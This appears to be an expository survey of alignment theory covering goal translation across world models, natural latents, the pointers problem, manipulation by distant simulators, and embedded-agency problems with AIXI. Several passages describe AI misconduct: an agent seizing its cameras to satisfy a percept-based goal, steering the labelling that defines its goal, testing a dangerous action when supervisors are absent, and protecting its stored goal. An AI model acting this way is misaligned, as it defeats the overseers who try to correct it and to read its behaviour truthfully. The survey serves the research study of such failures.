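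*The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) passes knowledge between two models through a third, more abstract model that is interventionally consistent with both, so neither model has to be a summary of the other. Both corridors can be described more coarsely as a left end, a right end and a space between them. This description can express the goal of standing at the right end, but not the goal of standing on the second square. It wouldn't meet a strict version of the consistency requirement, because the result of stepping right from the space between the ends depends on the exact square, which the description leaves out.

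There may also be no shared model. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) studies two agents with different languages and looks for a joint state space, a single set of possible states in which the statements of both languages make sense. If there is one, translating between the languages preserves which statements follow from which, but the theory doesn't guarantee that such a space exists.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) criticises the standard tests for causal abstraction, arguing that they rest on intuitions about which models should count as summaries of which. It shows that an accepted kind of abstraction can turn a model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions into one that doesn't. It also notes that existing definitions may rule out turning an incorrect model into a correct one. An agent in an ontological crisis needs to connect two such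 models, because its goal belongs to one that it now knows to be wrong.

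## Will different world models share the concepts a goal needs?

An agent could translate its goal much more easily if its old and new models both contained the thing the goal is about, and there is some reason to expect that they would. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) uses trees as an example. Trees occur all over the Earth, and an observer who examines one learns something about the others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise this pattern and use it to make predictions. Diamond seems similar, because great hardness and an unusual ability to conduct heat occur together in stone after stone. An agent with something like "diamond" in its model can therefore infer one property from the other, whether it describes the stones as atoms or as quantum fields.

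Different world models may not share the concepts a goal needs, because models that make the same predictions can differ completely inside, like the two models of a kettle. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem of indeterminacy famous. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a big, complicated neural network. If Alice's goal concerned the bias of the die, she couldn't assume that anything in Bob's network corresponded to it.

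### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's model contains a counterpart to a concept in hers. They suppose that both agents give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things. Each model explains these observations with a latent variable, A for Alice and B for Bob, which the agent infers rather than observes directly.

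Both latents have to meet a condition called mediation, which means that they explain everything the two parts have in common. Someone who knows A learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁:

P(x₁, x₂ | A) = P(x₁ | A) × P(x₂ | A).

A latent is redundant if either part alone is enough to work out its value. In the exact case, there are two functions f₁ and f₂ such that

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent meets both conditions, and the temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Measuring any moderately large region of the gas gives a precise estimate of its temperature. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the motions of the molecules in one region by measuring those in a distant region.

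If A is a natural latent, then B determines A, whatever latent Bob has chosen. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent for each value of B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can only always be equal if both are constant. Each value of B therefore allows only one value of A, which Alice can find by applying f₁ to any X₁ that Bob's model allows for that value of B.

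Conversely, if Alice's latent mediates and always has a counterpart in Bob's model, it must be natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁ to be a function of Bob's. Bob could equally well use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. In this sense the conditions are the most general possible, although weaker ones might be enough if Alice knew more about how Bob builds his models.

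### A biased coin

Suppose Alice and Bob watch two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin. Alice assumes the coin has some fixed bias, and at first considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob has no concept of bias. He counts heads, and after h heads in n flips he predicts heads on the next flip with probability (h + 1) / (n + 2). This rule gives exactly the same predictions as Alice's model. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, for example, both give heads a probability of about 0.70 on the next flip.

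Alice's latent is the coin's bias. Given the bias, all the flips are independent, so it mediates exactly. It is also approximately redundant, since either batch reveals a bias of 0.7 to within about 0.015. Bob can use the number of heads in the first batch as his latent, because nothing else about that batch affects his predictions for the second. His count nearly determines the bias, as the theorem leads us to expect. But Alice can't work out Bob's count from the bias, because a coin with a bias of exactly 0.7 often gives 690 or 710 heads.

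| Variable | Explains what the batches share | Readable from either batch |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Completely | Approximately |
| The side that came up more often in the first batch | Partly | Almost always |
| The bias together with the first flip | Completely | No |
| The first flip alone | Hardly at all | No |
| A constant | Not at all | Yes |

The first flip is visible only in the first batch. If Alice had a goal about that flip, another agent's model might contain nothing that corresponds to it. That agent's latent could be just the bias, and knowing that the bias is 0.7 still leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about any single flip.

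Wentworth and Lorell use a similar example to show that the theorem survives approximation. They measure the error in redundancy by how many bits of uncertainty about the latent remain after someone has seen only one part. For the side that came up more often, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, mostly from coins that are almost fair. In general, if the mediating latent has error ε_med and the redundant one has error ε_red, then

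uncertainty about the redundant latent, given the mediator ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red.

The bias mediates without error, so knowing it leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

### How close a match can be

Approximation is unavoidable. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers a fair bit that Alice sees directly and Bob sees through a channel that replaces it with a random bit 1 per cent of the time. The two still share 0.955 of the original 1 bit, but an exact natural latent no longer exists. Every combination of what Alice and Bob see is now possible, so a function of Alice's observation can always agree with a function of Bob's only if both are constant.

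*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how small the errors can be. It calls the information about a concept that one observer lacks and the other's view would supply a remainder. Let I stand for the information, in bits, that two things share. For any latent A,

remainder₁ + remainder₂ = I(A; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | A).

The remainders therefore come from anything A contains beyond what the views share, and from anything it fails to explain. When two views have a joint normal distribution and are almost identical, a latent that explains everything they share leaves each observer a remainder of about half a bit. A latent that explains slightly less does better, but the larger of its two kinds of error is still about a fifth of a bit.

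The coin also has a half-bit remainder. However many flips Alice has seen, an equal number from Bob doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the bias. This matters little for shared concepts, because with a million flips each, the two agents know the bias to within about 0.0005, and the missing half bit concerns digits that hardly any goal would depend on.

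These calculations allow a latent to contain random noise of its own, which the strict definition rules out. Researchers have tried to prove that whenever such a looser latent exists, a strict one exists with errors of a similar size. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof, but one step was wrong. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports counterexamples to a step, but also numerical evidence that the claim itself is true. A new proof appeared in August 2026. The question matters in practice because the looser kind is easier to find in data.

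### Would a goal about diamond survive?

A chemist can tell from either of two chips of the same stone whether the stone is diamond, so this fact is redundant. It isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't explain the impurities and isotope ratio that the chips also share. This doesn't matter for the goal, because the proof that B determines A requires only that B mediates and A is redundant. Any model that explains everything the chips have in common therefore determines whether the stone is diamond.

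The total amount of diamond in the universe isn't redundant, since nobody can work it out from one region. The agent would have to identify diamond stone by stone and add up the results, and its old and new models would have to divide the world into the same stones and chips. The theorem assumes that the models agree on the two parts. One could avoid this assumption by letting X₁ and X₂ be streams of percepts from two cameras, which every model has to predict. But then a redundant variable is a function of percepts, and an agent that maximises it can take over the cameras. It would have to fool both in the same way, which is harder than fooling one but not obviously beyond a powerful optimiser.

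The guarantee also doesn't cover facts that have no effect on anything the agents can observe, such as whether a permanently sealed box holds diamond or glass. Another agent's model may have no variable for the box's contents, even though a diamond maximiser cares about them.

The theorem assumes that both models predict the same things, but an agent changes its physics when some of its predictions fail. Wentworth and Lorell's partial answer is that natural latents carry over if the old theory correctly predicted the two parts in question and the new theory explains all the interactions between them. Diamond probably meets this condition when nuclear physics replaces a theory of indivisible atoms, because the old theory already predicted most of what happens to two chips of diamond on a workbench.

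The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy much better than disagreement about predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same project, describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is nearly certain that the output copies the input, the other is nearly certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2^−50. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback-Leibler divergence. Yet the first agent has an approximate natural latent that contains the whole message, while the second agent's natural latent is empty.

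A commenter questioned whether this was a defect, since a neuroscientist might reorganise their whole picture of the brain after reading one short paper, and an agent should be able to do the same. This seems right about learning, but it makes the example more worrying for goals, because an agent could lose the variable its goal refers to after learning very little. The post does show that one standard way of constructing natural latents limits the disagreement, but the limit gets looser as the number of variables grows.

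Natural latents don't settle which borderline cases a concept includes, either. An agent can read the isotope ratio from each chip as easily as the crystal structure, so a natural latent for the two chips records both. The agent can learn from it that a stone contains carbon-14, but the programmers still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

An agent that remakes the universe will also create things that were rare when it formed its concepts. Hardly any stones today are diamond on the surface and glass inside, so chips from the surface reliably show what the rest of a stone is made of. Suppose the agent's concept of a diamond is "a stone whose surface chips are diamond", and coating glass with diamond takes fewer resources than making solid diamond. The agent will then coat glass, and its actions will weaken the correlation between a stone's surface and its inside.

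### Evidence that concepts converge

Wentworth and Lorell think that different world models usually share concepts in practice. They point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too little information to pick one meaning from all the possible ones, so the babies must have worked out most of the likely candidates before they heard the word. Neural networks also seem to contain many features that people can interpret. Engineers have successfully merged different networks and grafted parts of one onto another, and Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

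Ziyin and Chuang prove that representations converge in deep linear networks, a simple case in which layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. If stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps, trains two of these networks, every pair of layers ends up with the same representation up to a rotation, even if the networks have different sizes and learn from different data. This is surprising because most of the solutions that fit the data best don't have this property. Quine's indeterminacy is real in this case, but the training method avoids it. The proof also suggests at least six ways the convergence can fail, and real networks are far more complicated.

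Agreement between networks doesn't show that they share people's concepts. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam written for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do. Otherwise the model may score well without understanding the concepts. For example, a model might define diamond perfectly and then apply the word in a way that no person who knew the definition would. Tests published in May 2026 found odd classifications of this kind, including models that classified several vegetables as fruits and treated words as a kind of vehicle or clothing.

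Where today's networks do share our concepts, this may be because they learn mostly from human-made text, photographs and code. An agent that learned physics from its own instruments might not share them, and nobody has such an agent to test. The evidence is also only loosely connected to the theorem, since finding similar features in two networks doesn't show that those features are redundant or that they mediate. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises work on natural latents for having too few worked examples and for being vague about how the mathematics applies to them.

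### The pointers problem

Even if an agent's model contains the concept of diamond, somebody still has to specify which part of the model the goal refers to. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, and in 2020 he considered it the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI with human values.

In one of his examples, an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks the person to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The person gives a low rank only to worlds with mass graves in the news. The AI may conclude that people mind genocide only when it gets reported.

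The AI could instead ask the person to rank its possible actions. That would work if the person could predict all the effects of each action, but people can't, and some actions don't fit into their models at all. A person who lived before modern science would have had no way to think about genetic engineering. The AI also can't learn everything people care about by watching how they behave. Someone may care about the happiness of a stranger whom none of their choices will ever affect, so their choices contain no information about how much they care.

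*The Pointers Problem* attributes these failures to one cause, that people's values are functions of latent variables in their own models. People want strangers to be happy, and they don't merely want to believe it. But what they value is defined in their own models, which may be wrong, and a more accurate model may contain nothing for their values to apply to. For example, someone might value the happiness of ghosts, and it is unclear what an AI should do for this person if there are no ghosts.

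Natural latents help with part of this by giving a test for when a concept must have a counterpart in another model. The concept of a tree is more likely to pass than the concept of a ghost. Natural latents help less with distinguishing happiness from a smile that hides misery, because the difference people care about may not show up in anything they observe. Even when the theorem guarantees a translation, Wentworth and Lorell note that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

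### Ways to point

Arbital calls a prior transparent if it is restricted to hypotheses that people know how to search, such as causal models. Its simplest example, which it calls unrealistic, is the dynamic Bayesian network, in which variables at one time step influence those at the next. The article assumes these networks can represent any program with limited memory. A richer language might include objects and a hierarchy of categories, so that the best hypothesis would already list diamond as, say, category 803,844.

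A program that looks for diamond by its structure, or as the cause of labelled pictures, may find several candidates. The agent could divide its utility among them in proportion to their probability, but Arbital recommends asking the programmers, especially if the candidates would lead to different plans. This makes sense because a weighted mixture may not be what anyone intended, as with the half-valued square in de Blanc's corridor.

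An agent that finds its goal by searching also gains an incentive to influence the search. Suppose "diamond" means whatever causes the labelled pictures. The agent might arrange for people to label many pictures of a material that is easier to make, so that its next search picks out that material instead. Arbital therefore calls for an analysis showing that the agent will treat the identity of diamond as a fact about the past that its decisions cannot affect.

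The article proposes a first experiment with an agent that learns a small causal model and has a goal about the cause of the cause of its percepts. Researchers could give the agent information that changes its model and check whether it still pursues the same thing. Later versions could use worlds in which the best model is ambiguous, so the agent has to plan while uncertain about what its goal refers to.

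### Distant simulators

Christiano's warning about simulators applies to any goal that the agent finds by looking for the most probable cause of its data. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a version of the problem for an inductor, a machine that only predicts. People give the inductor a string of bits from a sensor. A person in a sealed room will think for a year and then produce the next bits, and the inductor's prediction is supposed to reveal that person's answer a year early.

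Suppose that distant civilisations guess which strings people are likely to use. They build many inductors of their own and feed each one a guessed string, followed by a message that would manipulate anyone who trusted it as a prediction. If there are 999 such inductors for every genuine one, and an inductor that has seen the string assigns equal probability to being any of the thousand, it will assign a probability of 99.9 per cent to the next data being a message from the civilisations. An agent with a set of labelled pictures of diamonds could reason in the same way about where the pictures came from.

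The argument relies on guesses that nobody can check about what other civilisations would spend their resources on. But it doesn't require the agent to make a mistake, because if the copies existed in those numbers, the agent would be right to think it was probably one of them.

Even if the agent could tell simulations from reality, a civilisation could build physical copies of the Earth, which the post calls zoos, and interfere with the person in the room. The agent could give more weight to places where its decisions have more influence over the universe, since they would presumably have more influence on a natural Earth than in a zoo. But to measure influence, it would need to know which regions of space matter before learning anything about them. A civilisation could exploit any error in the measure by giving its zoos control over regions that only seem important.

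One could also penalise hypotheses that take a lot of computing, since a hypothesis with aliens in it has to describe far more than one person in a room. This might not work, according to the post, because a hypothesis could predict what the aliens would probably do without simulating them in detail. A commenter replied that the hypothesis would still have to simulate the aliens to find out which bits they send. The post says a neural network could plausibly be safe if it had to learn every step of its computation separately, but this would also remove most of the generality that made the universal prior attractive.

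Another commenter suggested letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code while adding almost nothing to their length. The true hypothesis could then use a short description of the agent's location, as the place in the world where this code is running, and might have about as much weight as the hostile ones. The agent would still have to act without knowing which was true. Past data wouldn't help much, because a careful simulator would send accurate data until a false prediction was most useful to it.

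## What goes wrong when an agent is modelled as separate from its world?

An agent can find itself in its model of the world only if the model includes the agent's own program running. None of AIXI's hypotheses contains the whole of AIXI, because its definition puts the agent on one side of the Cartesian boundary and the world on the other.

Demski and Garrabrant explain the boundary with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into images. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every possible game in his head in full, and he knows exactly what any sequence of presses would do in each. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it.

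Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, and her choice of action is another fact about that world. Her brain is too small to hold a complete model of the world. It is made of the same materials as everything else, so she can improve it, but an accident can also damage it.

### Where AIXI assumes the boundary

AIXI is an agent like Alexei. Its rule sums over environment programs q and picks the best policy p. The boundary appears in several parts of this rule.

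| Part of the definition | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Each q takes in actions and returns percepts | The world affects the agent only through percepts | Direct damage to the agent's memory or hardware |
| The policy p supplies every future action | The agent will always be able to carry out p | Losing the ability to plan |
| Every q is computable | AIXI, which is uncomputable, is not part of any q | Worlds that contain the agent |
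| A percept is whatever q outputs | The link between world and percept is known and fixed | Learning which physical events are the agent's percepts |

Wyeth and Hutter describe the second assumption as a belief that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. The third assumption would hold even if two identical AIXIs met, because neither could form a complete hypothesis about the other.

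Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, pictures the agent and its environment as two machines, Alice and Everett, each of which writes its output to the other's input tape. Alice can consider many programs as hypotheses about Everett, but each is only a rule for which bit comes next, so none describes Everett erasing her memory. A real machine's environment, however, can damage it directly, as a volcano would by melting it, whatever its sensors report.

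### The anvil problem

Suppose someone builds AIXI on an impossibly powerful physical computer, with a camera and a robot arm. The arm picks up an anvil, and AIXI considers dropping it on the computer. A person would predict that the computer will stop working, but AIXI can only predict its future percepts, and it assumes that it will still be there to respond to them. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI, Bensinger finds it hard to say what AIXI would expect. It might expect to keep seeing the laboratory, or to see better without the camera if dirt on the lens has often spoiled its view.

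One objection is that some of AIXI's programs do stop producing percepts. Bensinger replies that such a program needs extra bits to make it stop, and AIXI's past percepts, which have never stopped, don't favour it over a shorter program that continues. For example, if stopping when the anvil falls takes 10 extra bits, AIXI considers it about a thousand times less likely than continuing. If AIXI expects 100 units of future reward without the anvil and none after its percepts stop, it will drop the anvil for any expected gain above about 0.1 units. With no expected gain, even this small probability would deter it.

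A commenter on Bensinger's post argued that the anvil problem combines two difficulties. The first is that any agent that learns by trial and error can make a fatal mistake before it has the evidence to avoid it, whether or not it can model itself. Hutter's heaven and hell environments show this. The second is specific to AIXI: even good evidence about anvils and computers doesn't lead it to hypothesise that its own computation will end.

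People don't drop anvils on their heads, and Bensinger takes this as a sign that a better way of reasoning exists. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because human caution may depend on pain as much as on self-knowledge. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know they have bodies.

### Missing probability as an estimate of death

For an agent that can lose its percepts, the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

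L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history and action), summed over all possible next percepts e,

where ν is the agent's model of its environment. If the percepts have a total probability of 0.9, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying at this step. Death here means that no further percepts arrive, so the agent takes no further actions.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" represents an agent's possible death as the amount by which its probabilities for what it will observe next fall short of 1. The paper proves that a reward-maximising agent treats this shortfall exactly like a state that it can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. Designers therefore don't have to specify the value of death, but adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent does. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.6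 at each. Living is worth 6 and death 0, so it lives. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses death. The subtraction would make no difference if the agent's probabilities always added up to 1.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and its estimate of the danger falls as it survives. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability 0.1 at every step. The chance of surviving 50 steps in the deadly world is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. After surviving that long, AIXI gives the deadly world a probability of about 0.5 per cent, and puts its risk of dying at the next step at about 0.05 per cent. It concludes this even if it is in the deadly world, because an agent that dies learns nothing from its death. Martin and colleagues prove that on the path AIXI follows, its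 estimated risk tends to zero whatever the true risk. The estimate can stay high for actions it never takes, so AIXI might avoid a cliff it considers deadly while being almost certain that it will live forever.

This result shows that AIXI can represent death in one sense, because it can predict the end of its percepts. With non-negative rewards, it also has a reason to avoid that end. But the result doesn't ensure that AIXI expects its percepts to end when an anvil falls on its computer. The missing probability comes from programs that fail to produce another percept, and these programs don't have to fail when the hardware is in danger. The interpretation also covers only a complete end to the percepts, not damage that leaves the agent running but reasoning badly.

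### Can experience teach AIXI to look after itself?

AIXI can learn that an action lowers its reward without understanding why. The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* suggests that supervisors could reduce its reward a little when it starts to lift the anvil, and a little more each time it moves towards a cliff. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so after learning about eight dangers in this way, it should recognise a ninth.

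Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn which actions its supervisors punish, so a danger they overlooked would carry no penalty. Small punishments also wouldn't deter it if it suspected that a large reward lay at the bottom of the cliff. The punishment it expected might have to be about as large as all the reward it could otherwise earn. And if it noticed that punishment came only when someone's hand was near the button, it might test the cliff when nobody was there. Training could therefore prevent many familiar accidents under supervision, but it is less reliable against unforeseen dangers.

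The defender also suggests a scanner that reports the state of every transistor in AIXI's computer to AIXI, so that it could learn how the computer works and how each part affects its arm and camera. According to Bensinger, this doesn't change the formula, in which every future action comes from correct reasoning with intact memories. AIXI could predict what the scanner will report about a damaged memory chip without predicting that the damage will affect its reasoning.

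A commenter under *The Problem with AIXI* imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Whenever one breaks, AIXI stops receiving percepts from that place and can no longer act there. This answers much of Bensinger's argument about program length. The rule that a broken machine sends no percepts is short and covers every machine, and an exception for the last one would need extra bits. AIXI could therefore learn to expect no percepts if all its machines broke. The commenter accepted that it might still mishandle other changes to itself, such as cutting the cables between the machines.

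Some damage to the agent's reasoning looks just like a change in the environment. Suppose a pill gives AIXI 1 unit of reward but makes all ten of its later choices random. Each choice is between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. If AIXI assumes that it will keep choosing well, it values taking the pill at 11 and refusing it at 10. But suppose it has tried small doses that wear off, and has concluded that the pill causes something to scramble its actions before they reach the world. It now values the pill at 1 + 5 = 6 and refuses it, which is the right choice even though its explanation of why its actions fail is wrong.

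AIXI's formula doesn't help an approximate AIXI decide whether to upgrade its computer. A real machine makes mistakes that a faster one would avoid, but the formula assumes that all future choices will be the best possible, so it leaves out the value of better reasoning. Supervisors could reward particular upgrades, but the agent would then learn only which upgrades they like.

### The Heating Up game

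Soares uses the Heating Up game to show another limit of the standard model. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and can safely take one with action P. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, which is easy to compute but extremely laborious to undo. A thermometer in the box measures the agent's heat, and the box destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

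| How the agent reaches its choice | Action | Temperature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try to reverse the hash | P | Cool | 1 |
| Tries for a long time, then gives up | P | Too hot | 0 |
| Finds an efficient method | X | Cool | 10 |
| Searches by brute force | X | Too hot | 0 |

A standard environment program receives only the agent's actions. To describe this game for every agent, it would have to return different rewards for the same action, depending on how the agent arrived at that action. The Legg-Hutter measure therefore includes no environment that corresponds to the game. Whether an agent could find X while staying cool depends on the details of its hardware, which the measure leaves out.

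The designers could add the agent's temperature to its percepts. The agent might then learn over many rounds that its attempts at X end with a hot computer and no prizes. This would improve its predictions, but an agent that follows AIXI's formula still compares every policy before it acts, so it can't save energy by thinking less. The designers could also add an action that limits how much computing the agent does at the next step. The agent could learn how this setting affects its temperature, but it would still evaluate the setting as if a smaller limit left its choices just as good.

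### When the world is bigger than the agent

Replacing AIXI with a computable agent doesn't necessarily solve the problem, even though a computable world can contain a computable agent. Soares considers an inductor that includes only programs up to l bits long that run for at most t steps per turn. Running them all takes the inductor more than t steps per turn. Any world that contains the inductor must carry out those steps, so that world also exceeds the limit. The inductor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. Further evidence can't raise that probability, because an inductor of this kind learns by rescaling the probabilities it already has. Raising t doesn't help either, since the inductor then takes longer to run.

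*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises this limit by modelling an agent as a process that runs inside its environment. In this model, the number of the agent's possible internal states sets an upper bound on its capacity. An agent with 20 bits of memory, for example, has about a million internal states, however much there is to remember about its world.

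The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* argues that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one, because it can use generalisations, and that a small hypothesis could describe a large world in the same way. This seems right, but the agent must then manage without a hypothesis that is correct in every detail, whereas many results about learning assume realisability, meaning that the true environment has nonzero probability in the agent's prior.

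An agent can predict quite well without realisability. Suppose it starts by giving some hypothesis a probability of 1/1,024. If we measure prediction loss in bits, the agent's total loss can never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 10 bits, even if the hypothesis is false. This is why Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI doesn't really have to assume that the world is computable. Its predictions will be nearly as good as those of any computable predictor.

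But they note that without realisability, an agent's beliefs can oscillate forever, and its estimates of hidden variables and causes can be badly wrong. This matters more for a diamond maximiser than for an agent that only predicts its percepts, because the total amount of diamond in the universe is a hidden variable. A model could predict the agent's camera images well and still give the wrong total. Soares concludes that embedded agents will have to reason about worlds they can't compute, and in 2015 he knew of no satisfactory theory of how to do this.

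### What would happen if the agent acted otherwise?

AIXI compares actions by running each environment program with each possible action. For a deterministic agent inside a deterministic world, it isn't clear what should replace this step. The world has only one history, in which the agent takes one action. Soares asks what it would mean for the part of the world labelled "agent" to output something it doesn't output.

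Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It could calculate how much it expects to get if it takes the ten by using conditional probability:

P(gets $10 | takes ten) = P(gets $10 and takes ten) / P(takes ten).

If an agent choosing between $5 and $10 knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

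An agent that reasons by proof can go wrong differently. In a simplified version of their example, the agent knows its own source code and that of the world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for a proof of a statement S: "If I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0." If it finds a proof, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. S looks false, so the agent should take the ten. But if it searches for long enough, it will take the five:

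1. If a proof of S exists within the range of the search, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. It then gets 5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because logic treats an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. So if S has such a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much about itself.
4. Löb's theorem states that if we can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", we can prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and the agent finds it.

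The agent's reasoning contains no logical mistake. The claim that it gets 0 if it takes the ten is true only because it never takes the ten, and it never takes the ten because it has proved that claim. In this simple world, an agent that acts on the shortest proof about the two bills takes the ten. But if the world's code is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may again be misleading, like the proof of S.

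Uncertainty about its hardware doesn't necessarily help the agent either. Suppose it almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects an agent with damaged circuits to do other foolish things, so it predicts that going right will end badly. It therefore keeps going left, even if a healthy agent would do better by going right.

The designers could make the agent take each action at random from time to time, so that it learns what each one leads to. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will act randomly. Even then, it learns only what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. An occasional random theft might go unpunished, but an agent that stole whenever theft looked profitable wouldn't get the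 job.

People take the ten without difficulty, even though they might give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind", when asked what would happen if they took the five. The problem also looks easy from outside, because anyone describing it that way has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. AIXI's definition of the best action depends on the same division, so it no longer applies once the boundary is removed. Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the idea that counterfactuals are just something agents invent, but point out that it doesn't explain how successful agents invent useful ones.

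### Bridge hypotheses

An embedded agent needs bridge hypotheses, or claims about which physical events correspond to its percepts. Bensinger illustrates this with Cai, an agent in a world of coloured tiles that change according to fixed rules. Cai sees cyan, magenta and yellow. A physical hypothesis describes how the tiles change, and a bridge hypothesis might add that Cai sees cyan when the tile to its left is white.

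A more realistic Cai would itself be a large pattern of tiles, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. It could then learn that its percepts correspond to the state of the sensor tiles. If an anvil is about to hit those tiles, the physical hypothesis predicts that the sensor will break, and the bridge hypothesis then predicts that the percepts will stop. Cai doesn't need a special rule for death, or any experience of dying, to predict this. It could likewise predict the effects of a drug or an upgrade, such as a modification that would make it experience its surroundings as smells.

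AIXI's only bridge is that its percepts are the outputs of the environment program, and it can't revise this. It can model people's brains and predict what a drug will do to them, but it can't apply that prediction to itself because it has no hypothesis in which it is the same sort of thing as they are.

The agent still has to distinguish its percepts from the things that cause them. Bensinger describes TALE-SPIN, a 1976 story-writing program that represented falling as being moved by a character called gravity. When an ant fell into a river, the program inferred that gravity was in the river too, and that gravity drowned because it had no friends to rescue it. An agent that confused its data with physical objects could make similar mistakes, such as trying to calculate the angular momentum of the bits 000110.

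Bridge hypotheses also need prior probabilities. One simple rule would give a world of w bits with a bridge of b bits the weight 2^−(w + b). A 100-bit world with a 20-bit bridge would then be 1,024 times as likely as a 60-bit world with a 70-bit bridge. The rule has to count the bridge's length because a complicated enough bridge could match almost any sequence of percepts to almost any world. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger proposes looking for simple worlds with simple bridges, but he acknowledges that this is still informal and that a precise version might have worse flaws than AIXI.

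### What naturalised induction would have to specify

Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* defines the problem as building an algorithm that learns from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it describes. No such algorithm exists. Soares first wants a precise definition of success, like the one Solomonoff gave for prediction, and identifies three open questions.

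**Which worlds embed the agent?** Solomonoff tests a predictor against every computer program, but almost none of these programs contain that predictor. We could restrict the test to worlds that contain it, but nobody has a good definition of what it means for a program to embed an algorithm. The set of test worlds must also include the real one. Present-day physics seems computable to any finite precision, though it may turn out to be wrong. Bensinger mentions that designers might have to include or rule out time travel and physical processes that no ordinary computer could simulate.

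Success is harder to score when an agent is part of its world. A Solomonoff inductor receives a fixed stream of bits, so we can measure how well it predicts them, but an embedded agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. It could predict very well by sitting in an empty, dark room, and it isn't obvious that we should count this as learning. The environment can also change the agent, so the thing we are scoring may not stay the same.

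**What prior should we use?** The score should give more weight to simple worlds, but program length may not be the right measure of a world's simplicity. The prior may also have to account for the agent's existence. For example, if a world contains several copies of the agent, the agent needs a rule for how likely it is to be each of them.

### Applying the goal to the agent itself

The boundary also affects how an agent pursues a goal about the world. Bensinger imagines a Cai that wants as many grey tiles as possible and can locate itself in its world. It protects its sensor because, if the sensor broke, its actions would fit its surroundings less well and it would make fewer grey tiles. It protects its motor for a similar reason, and also the part of its brain that stores its goal, since a Cai with a different goal would make fewer grey tiles. The programmers don't have to list these dangers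 in advance.

An agent can have a goal about the world and still treat itself as separate from the world, as Mennen's version of AIXI does. Bensinger accepts that such an agent is possible but finds its behaviour hard to predict. It might tamper with its camera because it believed this changed the world itself, whereas an ordinary AIXI would tamper with it to change its percepts.

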